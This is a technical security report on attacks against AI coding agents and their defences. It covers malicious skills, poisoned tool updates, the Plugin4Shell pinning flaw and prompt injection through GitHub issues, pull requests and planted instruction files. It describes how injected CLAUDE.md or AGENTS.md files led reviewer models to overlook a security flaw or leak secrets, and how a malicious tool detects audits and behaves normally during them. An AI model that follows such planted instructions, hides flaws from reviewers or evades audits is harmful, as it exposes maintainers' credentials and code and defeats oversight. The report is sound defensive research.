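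Liu and colleagues wrote 12 malicious skills that contain no code, six to steal data and six to run code from an outside server. Each skill describes a harmful action in ordinary prose, as if it were a company rule, and the model writes the code itself. A skill might, for example, present the theft of environment variables as routine monitoring. The researchers combined each skill with 50 ordinary programming tasks and ran the resulting 600 cases on three harnesses with three models.

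Data theft counted as a success only if the researchers' server received all the targeted secrets. Its success rate ranged from 28.00% (MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw) to 77.67% (GPT-5.4 mini in Codex). The success rate for running outside code ranged from 2.67% (GLM-5 in Claude Code) to 67.33% (MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw).

Liu and colleagues have only weak evidence for what they see as a paradox, that better-aligned models are easier to deceive because they follow company rules more faithfully. GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most data, averaging 62.11% against 36.00% for MiniMax-M2.7, but MiniMax-M2.7 ran outside code more than twice as often, at 64.44% against 30.56% for GPT-5.4 mini.

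Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard, which uses classifiers to judge the meaning of a text, flagged any of the 12 skills. The same scanners caught 91.61% and 99.81% of skills built with Qu and colleagues' method. The researchers who wrote the 12 skills designed them to avoid detection, so the result does not show that other scanners would miss them. They propose having a separate model work out what a skill's instructions would do and compare this with the permissions the skill declares, but they did not test the approach.

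Both studies assume that the user has installed the malicious skill and the agent has loaded it, so their percentages don't measure how likely a team is to encounter such a skill. The studies show that reviewers have to read a skill's examples, templates and prose as carefully as its scripts.

### An experiment with malicious updates

Kan and colleagues tested all four kinds of malicious extension, concentrating on updates that change a tool's code, an attack they call ETUDE (Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution). The updated tool keeps its name, description and inputs and still does its job correctly, but it also performs a harmful action each time the agent uses it. The request and the result both look normal, so the model has no sign of the attack.

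The experiment covered seven harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the first part, all seven used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The user asked for some text to be tidied with a tool that cleans up Markdown, a simple formatting language. The malicious version of the tool had one of three objectives:

- to read a file of fake credentials and send it to an outside server
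- to place an order through a test service
- to overwrite a research note with specified text.

The researchers looked for the result on the server, in the order service or in the file, and ignored the model's report. They ran 100 tasks for each combination of harness and objective, for a total of 2,100 for each kind of attack.

They also added an admission check, which the harnesses do not normally have. Before a tool's first use, a language model reviewed its source code using part of Cisco's MCP Scanner. The model did not review the code again after an update.

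| Malicious part | Attack succeeded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's code, from installation | 0% | The admission check never let the tool run |
| Tool's description, from installation | 2.9% | The admission check withheld the tool in 95 of 105 rounds |
| Tool's code, added by an update (ETUDE) | 100% | None |
| Tool's description, added by an update | 20.2% | The model often did not make the extra tool call |

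The 100% is rounded, as the detailed results include two failures in 2,100 tasks. In 99.6% of tasks, the user also received the correctly cleaned text. Across the whole study, which includes other models and tools, Kan and colleagues report that ETUDE succeeded in 97.6% of cases and the agent completed the user's task in 95.9%.

The choice of model made little difference to ETUDE. With four model configurations on the seven harnesses, its success rate ranged from 80% to 100%, while the success rate of updates to the description ranged from 0% to 100%. ETUDE only requires the model to call the tool correctly. In tests with another tool, which calculated statistics from tables, the model sometimes passed badly formatted data, and the tool stopped before it reached the calculation or the malicious code.

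An updated description has an effect only if the model obeys it, and the harness can influence whether it does. With the same model, the new description led to the extra tool call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suspect that differences between the harnesses' own prompts explain this. The 20.2% average also understates the damage. Descriptions changed the research note in 42.4% of tasks, but only 14.4% of tasks produced the exact text that counted as a success.

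The experiment has important limits. Kan and colleagues wrote the tools and the malicious updates themselves, and assumed the attacker already controlled the tool's releases. They also installed each update through the harness's normal reload mechanism, so the results do not show how quickly a malicious update would reach real users. The 0% for tools that were malicious from the start is due to the admission check the researchers added. Without it, the same code would presumably have run at installation as easily as it did after an update.

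All seven harnesses ran the changed code under the permissions granted to the old version. This finding is more useful than the success rate near 100%, which is unsurprising for a program that runs with the user's permissions and that nobody inspects. Some harnesses asked the user to approve individual tool calls, but the user recognized the tool and could not see that its code had changed.

### Telling malicious updates from legitimate ones

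An exact hash detects every change, including legitimate ones. Kan and colleagues therefore tried a looser check based on TLSH, a hash that gives similar values for similar files. The harness measures the distance between the old and new files and accepts the update only if it is below a set threshold. They tested the check on the three malicious updates and 40 legitimate ones, half of them small edits and half new features.

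| Threshold | Malicious updates blocked | Legitimate updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

No intermediate threshold solves the problem, because any threshold high enough to admit all the legitimate new features also admits two of the malicious updates. Those two updates had distances of 145 and 156, while the new features had distances of 173 to 221.

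The original file in this test was only 808 bytes long, so even a short addition changed it considerably. The same addition would change a larger file much less. When Kan and colleagues added malicious code to copies of files from two real tool servers, they measured distances of only 9 and 3. A routine maintenance edit to the first file had a distance of 22. A very strict threshold would therefore block ordinary maintenance and still let a small attack through.

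Reviewing the code itself worked much better as long as the code was readable. The language model used for the admission check now also reviewed every update, and rejected 98.3% of the malicious ones. The researchers then obfuscated the code with PyArmor, a tool some companies use to protect their intellectual property by making Python programs unreadable. The rejection rate fell to 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks despite the review.

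The reviewer also rejected seven of 100 harmless obfuscated tools, almost the same proportion, so it evidently could not distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones when the code was obfuscated. It accepted all 100 harmless tools with readable code.

Two other scanners did no better in a small test with three malicious packages and 20 legitimate ones. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every obfuscated one, whether or not it was malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the reverse. A team that tested SkillSpector only on obfuscated malware would see a perfect detection rate and discover the problem only when it tried legitimate packages.

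A reviewer also needs to see the whole program. When Kan and colleagues showed their reviewer only the first 2,000 characters, the excerpts left out the malicious parts, and it rejected none of 15 readable malicious samples. With the full source, it rejected 14.

The third defence was a runtime audit, which ran the tool in an isolated environment and recorded what it did. It also worked on obfuscated code, because the tool still had to open a file or make a connection. The audit raised an alert for all 30 malicious samples and for none of the 30 harmless ones.

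An audit can reveal only what a tool does during the test. One malicious tool attacked only when given certain inputs, so audits that used other inputs found nothing. Another detected that it was in the test environment and behaved normally there. It passed all ten audits, then carried out its attack in all ten ordinary runs.

In a separate test with long documents, each audit took 112.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for a code review. Auditing 200 updates one after another would take about 6.3 hours and cost about $1.40 in model fees, though a team could run several audits at once. Time and fees would grow mainly with coverage, because each additional input or environment needs another run.

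### Pinning and its failure in Plugin4Shell

With pinning, the harness keeps using the approved version of a plugin until someone chooses another, so nobody has to judge each update as it arrives. Many plugins are stored in Git repositories, which identify each saved version, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can list the commit its reviewers approved, and the harness should then install that commit even if the plugin's owner publishes a new one.

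Four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the approved commit but did not check which version they received. AIR Security published the flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, on 17 September 2026.

The cause was that Git may choose the branch when a name could mean either a branch or a commit, and some hosting services allow branch names that look exactly like commit hashes. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agents install different code while the marketplace's record still showed the approved commit. Gemini CLI had a related flaw involving a different name.

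The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account, but did not need to compromise the marketplace. Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that victims with automatic updates turned on did not have to click anything. The malicious plugin then ran with the user's full access.

The fix is for the harness to check which commit it actually has after downloading the plugin, and to stop if this differs from the approved one. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix.

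Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Update to that version or later |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | Update to that version or later |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Use only plugins hosted on GitHub, and turn off automatic updates where possible |
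| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users | Stop installing plugins from marketplaces, or change to another agent |

The advice for Copilot is based on AIR Security's remark that GitHub, unlike some other hosts, rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. Restricting the host does not help with Gemini CLI's version of the flaw. Codex's changelog lists the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not. A company that updates Claude Code only when the notes list a security fix would have remained vulnerable. Digital Matters found no CVE number or advisory from any of the four vendors, so a scanner that relies on CVE records may also miss the flaw.

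In its article on Plugin4Shell, AIR Security rightly concludes that the harness must verify the version, because a marketplace cannot control what happens on the user's computer. The company exaggerates when it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, since the same article describes its earlier work on hijacked skills.

### Why a matching hash does not show that code is harmless

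A correct pin would have stopped Plugin4Shell, but only because the approved version was harmless. If a reviewer approves a malicious version, pinning keeps everyone on it.

Checking a release's signature and provenance attestation (a signed record of where the release came from) exposes an outsider who replaces the file, but not a dishonest maintainer who publishes a malicious update. The maintainer's signature will be valid, and the attestation will be accurate.

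The same code can behave differently in different environments. The tool that passed all of Kan and colleagues' audits later carried out its attack because its environment had changed, though its bytes were the same. A program can also download new instructions after it starts, and the program's hash does not cover them.

Kan and colleagues therefore recommend tying permission to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change to the code requires a new decision. They also recommend a separate limit on what that code can do, to reduce the harm if the decision was wrong.

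### A procedure for the example project

The example project's maintainers want to give the coding agents on their laptops a tool server, written by a stranger, that tidies the Markdown in their release notes. They go through four stages.

1. **Admission.** The maintainers first write down what the tool needs, which is to receive text and return text. They read its source code, its tool descriptions and any examples or templates that the model will see. For each instruction, they ask what it would make the agent run, change or send. They also run a scanner over the complete source. They reject obfuscated code, and they reject compiled programs that they cannot build from readable source.
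2. **Pinning.** They record the hashes of the tool's code, its descriptions and every package it depends on, then turn off automatic updates. A start-up check like the one for configuration files refuses to run the tool if any hash differs.
3. **Renewed review.** When a new version appears, a maintainer reads the differences and checks whether the project has changed hands. A new network connection or a request for credentials needs a good explanation. The maintainer audits the new version with several realistic inputs, and only then replaces the hashes.
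4. **Runtime limits.** The tool runs in a sandbox with no network connection, no credentials and no access to the maintainers' files.

Rejecting obfuscated code will exclude some legitimate commercial products. The maintainers can accept this for a text formatter, which is easy to replace. A company that depends on an obfuscated extension has to rely much more on runtime limits, because neither a person nor a language model can review the code properly.

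The review at stage three delays every update, including those that fix security flaws. The maintainers can review urgent fixes first, but they should not skip the review, since an attacker can call a malicious update urgent. If they have many extensions, removing unused ones will save more work than speeding up the reviews.

Even if the earlier stages had failed, the runtime limits would have prevented all three of ETUDE's harmful actions: reading the credentials, contacting the order service and changing the research note. The tool could still return altered release notes or text intended to mislead the model, so a maintainer should read the notes before publishing them.

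These limits give less protection when an extension needs wide access to do its job. A tool server that posts comments on the hosting site, for example, needs a network connection and a credential. The maintainers can give it a token that permits only comments, but a malicious version could still post private text the agent had given it access to.

The maintainers cannot apply this procedure to a remote tool server, because its code runs on someone else's computer. They can save its tool descriptions and require approval when these change, but the operator can change the code behind them at any time. ETUDE left the descriptions unchanged, so this check would not have detected it. The maintainers should therefore send a remote server only information they are willing to share with its operator.

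## Running agents in automated build and review workflows

A person who runs an agent on a laptop chooses the task and can watch what happens. In an automated workflow, a stranger may start the agent by opening an issue, and the run can finish before any maintainer sees it. The runner also holds credentials that the stranger could not obtain directly.

### From a repository event to a running agent

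Most of the research concerns GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A project keeps its workflow files in one folder, and each file lists the events that start the workflow, such as a new issue, a comment, a pull request, a set time or the end of another workflow. When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts one or more jobs, each of which carries out a list of steps on a runner. A step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another repository.

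Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish actions that start their coding agents. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude Code action, 2,200 to the Codex action and 1,600 to the Gemini CLI action.

GitHub gives each job a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which can read or change the repository as far as the workflow's permissions allow. The workflow can also use secrets stored in the repository's settings, such as the model provider's API key. Many workflows begin with `actions/checkout`, which copies the project onto the runner. By default, it also saves the token in a file there so that later Git commands can use it to authenticate.

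When a pull request comes from a fork (a copy of the project under someone else's account), the ordinary `pull_request` trigger withholds the repository's secrets from the job, while `pull_request_target` supplies them. Maintainers who want an agent to review outsiders' work automatically therefore have a strong reason to choose `pull_request_target`.

Text written by an outsider can reach the model in several ways. The workflow file may contain a placeholder for the title or text of a GitHub issue, which GitHub fills in before the agent starts. The agent may also fetch the issue itself with a tool. In a pull request, the checkout step copies the contributor's files onto the runner, and the harness may load some of them as guidance for the agent.

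### Steering the agent, or the script that runs after it

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published PromptPwnd, an attack in which text from issues and pull requests led agents to misuse their access to a repository. Isbarov and colleagues also cite Comment and Control, an attack Aonan Guan published in April 2026 that stole credentials through Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot.

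*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools and steers how the agent uses them. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer without checking it properly, so the attack works even if the model has no tools.

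OpenAI's workflow for labelling issues in the Codex repository contained both flaws. It put the title and text of each new issue in Codex's prompt, and a setting let any GitHub user start the workflow, so an attacker could try to steer Codex. A later job applied the labels from Codex's answer to the issue, which gave the attacker influence over that job too. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

A GitHub template for summarising new issues had a worse flaw. It pasted the model's summary directly into a shell command, which allowed command injection. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary as a variable, which the shell does not parse as code. Projects that had already copied the template kept the old version, and Wang and colleagues found it in 93 workflows.

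Google's example workflow for sorting issues on a schedule checked the labels Gemini returned but not the issue numbers. An attacker could therefore use one issue to change the labels on a different issue or pull request. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but more than 100 other workflows had already adopted the example or a close variant.

### How many workflows were exploitable

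Wang and colleagues wrote a program, TaintAWI, that reads workflow files without running them. It traces an outsider's text from the event that triggers the workflow to prompts and later scripts, then checks whether anything stops an outsider from starting the agent. The researchers reviewed every flagged workflow by hand.

| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Examined, from 10,792 repositories | 13,392 |
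| Had a path from an outsider's text to a prompt or script | 881 |
| Had an effective check that blocked the path | 362 |
| Flagged as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed as exploitable | 496 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 343 |

The researchers confirmed flaws in 496 of 13,392 workflows (3.7%), but this is not a full estimate of how common the flaws are. They judged from the files that an outsider could exploit these workflows but did not attack each one, so some may be safe in practice because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

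Other errors make the figure too low. The researchers checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities among them. Those scanners had raised thousands of alerts, so TaintAWI probably missed many more. The study also left out workflows that start an agent directly from the command line.

Text that an agent fetches itself is another gap. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it retrieve the text through a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it, so a workflow could follow the advice and pass the scan but still be open to prompt injection.

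GitHub's `ai-inference` action accounts for 79.2% of the confirmed cases. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, without giving the model tools. The number of confirmed cases for each action, per workflow that uses it, differs greatly between actions.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
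| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The Claude Code and Codex actions have built-in controls over who can start them, while the other two leave this to the workflow's author. That probably explains much of the difference, although the copied GitHub template also raised the count for `ai-inference`.

Only 21 of the 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions in the study had an explicit check on the caller. Excluding the 301 that turned out not to use a language model leaves 732, of which at most 2.9% had such a check. Workflow authors seldom add one themselves. Of the 881 workflows with a dangerous path, 335 had an effective check in the action and only 56 had one in the workflow itself. Safe defaults in a few popular actions would therefore protect more projects than advice to every maintainer.

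The researchers prioritized 187 of the previously unknown cases, but reporting them was difficult because 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

### Instruction files in unmerged pull requests

Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks in live workflows. For each run, their framework created a new GitHub repository, installed a workflow, submitted the attack as an issue or pull request, checked the result and deleted the repository. They tested only fully automated workflows, which start without a maintainer's approval.

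The study covers eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks were designed to steal credentials, make a reviewer overlook a flaw, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Some attacks did not apply to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations tested, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

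The researchers ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub the five results always agreed. But a combination that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%.

The most serious weakness was in how the agents load instruction files. The checkout step copies the pull request's version of the project, including any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md the contributor added. The harness then loads that file as if it were guidance from the project's owner, before the model reviews the pull request.

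In one test, the pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret tokens. The time each comparison took could help an attacker guess the token. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file stating that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude raised only points unrelated to security and wrote that the module handled the comparisons appropriately. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

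The table shows how many attacks worked with each model, depending on where the researchers put the instructions. It excludes the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline.

| Model | In the text of an issue or pull request | In an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
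| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most of these models resisted attacks in a pull request's description but not in a file that the harness presented as the owner's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, so the choice of model matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both, so a maintainer can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

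The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of two attacks to check whether the exact wording mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, every paraphrase worked when placed in an instruction file but failed when placed in the pull request's description. The same two instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, text in the description could also steal a token, perhaps because that agent gives the description the same authority as the instruction file.

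The Gemini results depend partly on a change the researchers made to Google's example workflow. The example uses the `pull_request` trigger, which gives no secrets to pull requests from forks. The researchers replaced it with `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning. Their attack to steal the Gemini API key therefore applies only to projects that also use `pull_request_target`.

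The Claude and Codex workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger, and *GitInject* does not explain how those agents got a model key for pull requests from forks. Its results are therefore better evidence of what an agent does once running than of how often an outsider can start one.

### What the countermeasures stop and what they cost

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks with each defence in place.

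| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Checkout does not save the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | False reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | False reviews, running up the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Two attacks in the description, running up the bill |
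| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing in this test |
| Agent can advise but cannot merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, though the agent could no longer merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One false review, running up the bill |
| The same three, plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing in this test |

Every project should set `persist-credentials: false` in its checkout step, which stops the step from saving the token. The change takes one line and had no downside in these tests. It does not protect the model provider's key, which the harness holds separately.

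Removing Markdown files is a cruder defence. It prevents the agent from reviewing documentation, and it covers only the instruction files that the researchers tested. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from files in another format, and the Claude Code action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A list of forbidden file types would need an update whenever a vendor added support for a new one.

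Restricting the agent to trusted authors scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list. The restriction would not stop a hostile instruction file that someone had already merged, and outside contributors would lose their automatic reviews. The poor score for an advisory agent is also misleading because it counts false reviews as successful attacks. Those reviews do less harm when a person has to decide on the merge and does not rely on the agent's verdict.

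An attack that runs up the repository owner's bill is hard to block because it only makes the agent do more of its normal work. A pull request with the longest description GitHub allows cost the owner $1.11 in model fees when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused. The researchers paid for individual runs and did not mount a sustained attack.

### Why simulators missed most of the working attacks

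Testing in live repositories is slow, so the researchers checked whether three existing simulators would have predicted the live results. They adapted their attacks for the simulators and compared the predictions with live results for 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In the live workflows, 14 channels worked and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Working attacks found | Failed attacks wrongly predicted to work | Overall agreement |
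|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

Of the three simulators, AgentDojo was the best at finding real attacks, but it still missed 71.4% of them. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often only because they predicted that every attack would fail. Ranking the simulators by overall agreement would therefore favor those that found no attacks.

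The simulators missed attacks because they did not reproduce some details of the runner. On a real runner, a model that looked for the saved token found it. The simulated shell had no token file, so the search returned nothing and the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network restrictions that stopped some attacks in practice.

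A GitHub rule can also stop an attack. In one test, text in an error log led Claude to move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs, which came from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried again from a fork, the workflow never started because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs. They dropped the attack from their results.

None of the three simulators was meant to model build systems, and 14 working channels is a small sample. A simulator with realistic runner files would presumably do better. Until one exists, a maintainer should test a workflow in a disposable repository and submit the attacks from an account without special access.

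### Flaws in the vendors' own workflows

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on workflows belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the attacks worked in the vendors' own repositories with default configurations. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that in each case, one part of the system classified something as safe and a more powerful part relied on that classification.

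Anthropic needed three repairs. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, describes how each one exposed another assumption:

- The Claude Code action approved certain Git commands in advance after 23 checks for suspicious characters. One Git option could start another program without using any of those characters, so an outsider's issue could run code and steal the workflow's secrets. Anthropic removed general shell access from the defaults.
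- Claude Code still ran more than 40 "read-only" commands without asking. A separate rule kept some of them inside the project folder but omitted others, so the agent could read secrets elsewhere on the runner and publish them in the job's report. Anthropic first said that the file restriction was never meant as a security barrier, then closed the route through the report.
- Claude Code's web tool could visit about 98 approved sites without asking. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people download it. By choosing which files to request, a hijacked agent could reveal a secret through the public download counts.

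OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the last flaw a severity of 6.0 out of 10 and lists version 2.1.163 as the fix. This moderate score understates what the whole series allowed, because the record does not cover the two earlier flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) listed no exploitation, but that entry dates from the day of publication. Microsoft (2026) separately reported that the Claude Code action could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub.

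Google tried to protect secrets by removing them from the environment of the process that ran Gemini's commands, but the parent process still held them, and a command could read them there. Isbarov and colleagues stole the Gemini key through the same weakness. Google's list of allowed commands should have prevented this, but Gemini CLI did not enforce the list's detailed restrictions in the mode that automatically approves every tool call.

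OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, describes that flaw and another that did not depend on the model. In the second flaw, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder without asking when it ran in automated jobs, and loaded the folder's settings, so a malicious settings file in a pull request could run code. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that this code ran on the host before the sandbox started.

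Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its action. Automated jobs now load a project's settings only if the workflow explicitly trusts the folder, and the list of allowed commands now applies in automatic mode. The change can break existing workflows. Google tells maintainers to restore the old behaviour with an environment variable if all their inputs are trustworthy, and to harden the workflow before setting the variable if strangers can submit input. A maintainer who sets it just to fix a failing job could reopen the flaw.

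Under version 3 of the standard scoring system, OSV rates the flaw's severity at 10.0 and INCIBE rates it at 7.8, although INCIBE also lists 10.0 under version 4. Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that the CVE record did not appear until 24 June, so a team that waited for it would have lost two months. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reported no known exploitation as of 15 November.

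OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read an issue from an outsider and was not supposed to use any tools, but it could still write an AGENTS.md file. Ordinary code then checked the first run's answer without checking the folder, found nothing wrong, and started the second run, which had a GitHub token. The second run loaded the AGENTS.md file as trusted guidance.

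OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities now have patches, which is true of the vendors' own repositories and products. OpenAI's change does not alter workflows that other projects wrote on the same pattern, and Underhill warns that these may still be vulnerable.

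### Setting up a workflow

Maintainers can take the following precautions in order. The early ones stop some attacks before the model starts, and the later ones limit what a hijacked model can do.

1. Restrict who can start the agent. The action or the workflow should check this, because an instruction in the prompt to ignore injections relies on the model under attack. The check has to cover automated accounts too. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the Claude Code action did not verify that a person had started it, which let attackers bypass the restriction. A check on the caller also does nothing about text that was already there. If a maintainer asks the agent to look at a stranger's issue, or a schedule starts the job, the agent still reads the stranger's words.

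2. Load configuration from the trusted branch. Instruction files, settings, hooks and helper scripts should all come from the project's main version. The harness should start in that version and receive the contributor's files as material to examine, in a separate folder that it does not search for guidance. This lets the agent review changes to documentation, which removing every Markdown file would prevent.

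3. Separate the job that reads from the job that writes. The reading job sees the outsider's text and cannot change the repository. The writing job has a token but runs no model and receives only a small result. The jobs need separate runners and separate copies of the project, or a file left by the reading job may control the writing job, as happened at OpenAI.

4. Minimise tokens and secrets. Each job should declare the few permissions it needs, and the checkout step should not save its token. Removing a key from a command's environment is insufficient if the command can inspect the process that started it, so the key must stay outside the sandbox. A review job never needs a publishing credential.

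5. Validate the output. A script should compare each value with a list of permitted answers and pass it as data, never as part of a command. It should also check which issue or pull request the value will affect, which Google's example failed to do. Free text is harder to validate. A script can limit a review's length, but it cannot tell whether the review is honest.

6. Require a person's approval where automation is not worth the risk. GitHub can hold a workflow from an outside contributor until a maintainer allows it to run. While the run is on hold, the outsider can neither steal a secret nor spend the project's money. Once the maintainer approves it, the agent is as exposed as before, so the maintainer has to read the contribution first, including any instruction files. Approval should cover one exact version, since the contributor may add something hostile afterwards.

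These precautions take time because two jobs take longer to start than one and need a defined format for passing results. People running small projects may find it easier to drop the agent from a task than to maintain the extra workflow, and that is often the right decision when the agent saves only a few minutes a week.

### The example project's two agents

The example project's labelling agent has to accept issues from anyone because its purpose is to sort strangers' reports. The maintainers have already replaced its shell with a tool that applies one of twelve labels. But the GitHub permission to change labels also lets a job edit issues and post comments, so the maintainers move the token with that permission to a separate job.

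The review agent, by contrast, can be delayed a few hours with little harm, so it starts automatically only for the project's members. For everyone else, a maintainer first looks through the pull request and approves that version.

| Job | Who can start it | What it receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | Anyone who opens an issue | The issue's title and text, and access to the model | Nothing |
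| Apply the label | Only the choosing job | One label, and the issue number from GitHub's own record of the event | The issue |
| Run the tests | Members, or a maintainer for an outsider | The contributor's code, with no network or credentials | Nothing outside its virtual machine |
| Write the review | Only the testing job | The proposed change, the test results and access to the model | Nothing |
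| Post the review | Only the writing job | The review, and the pull request number from GitHub's record | Comments on the pull request |

None of these jobs shares a build cache with the nightly release. In the two jobs that use a model, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the provider's key.

Even if an attacker uses a GitHub issue to take complete control of the model in the job that chooses labels, they can mislabel only that issue, because the next job takes the issue number from GitHub and ignores any number in the model's answer.

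The attacker can still spend the project's money by opening many long issues. At the prices in *GitInject*, having Claude Opus 4.7 read the longest text GitHub allows would cost about $0.11. If the job calls the model once, accepts only a short answer and runs at most 100 times a day, the attacker can waste about $11 a day. Issues beyond the limit wait for a maintainer to label them by hand.

A hostile pull request is harder to contain. If it adds an AGENTS.md file, the harness ignores that file and loads the one from the main branch, but the model still sees the new file as part of the proposed change and might follow it. The model cannot merge anything or reach a token, but it can write a review that leaves out a serious flaw, and the review's format and length would look normal. The maintainers therefore treat the agent's comments as a list of things to check, and they read every change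 to security code and workflow files themselves, even when the agent has found nothing wrong.

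## Protecting the build and release of the agent's own code

A maintainer can read every change to an agent's source and still ship malicious code, because users run a package that an automated job built from the source, not the source itself. Many code editors install new versions automatically, so one altered release can run on thousands of computers within hours, with access to each user's files and credentials.

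### Where an attacker can insert a change

Once someone merges a change into the main branch, the release workflow builds it with dependencies and cached files, then uploads the result to the registry. Gazzillo's *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* distinguishes program code, which ends up in the product, from pipeline code, which builds, tests and releases the product. An attacker who changes the pipeline code can alter the product without editing its program code.

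| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Commits code with a stolen credential, or gets a change merged | Amazon Q Developer, 2025 |
| Build scripts | Changes what the build reads and includes | XZ Utils, whose altered build unpacked a backdoor from files disguised as test data |
| Build system | Takes over the machines that compile the product | SolarWinds, where the build system inserted a backdoor into the source |
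| Tools that the pipeline downloads | Alters a tool on its publisher's site | Codecov, a testing tool whose altered script sent its customers' credentials to the attackers |
| Shared cache | Replaces stored files that a release job will reuse | TanStack, 2026 |
| Publishing credential | Uploads a package directly, without using the pipeline | Cline, 2026 |

Whoever controls the registry could also serve a different file under an existing version number. Hashes and signatures defend well against that, but much less well against the attacks in the table.

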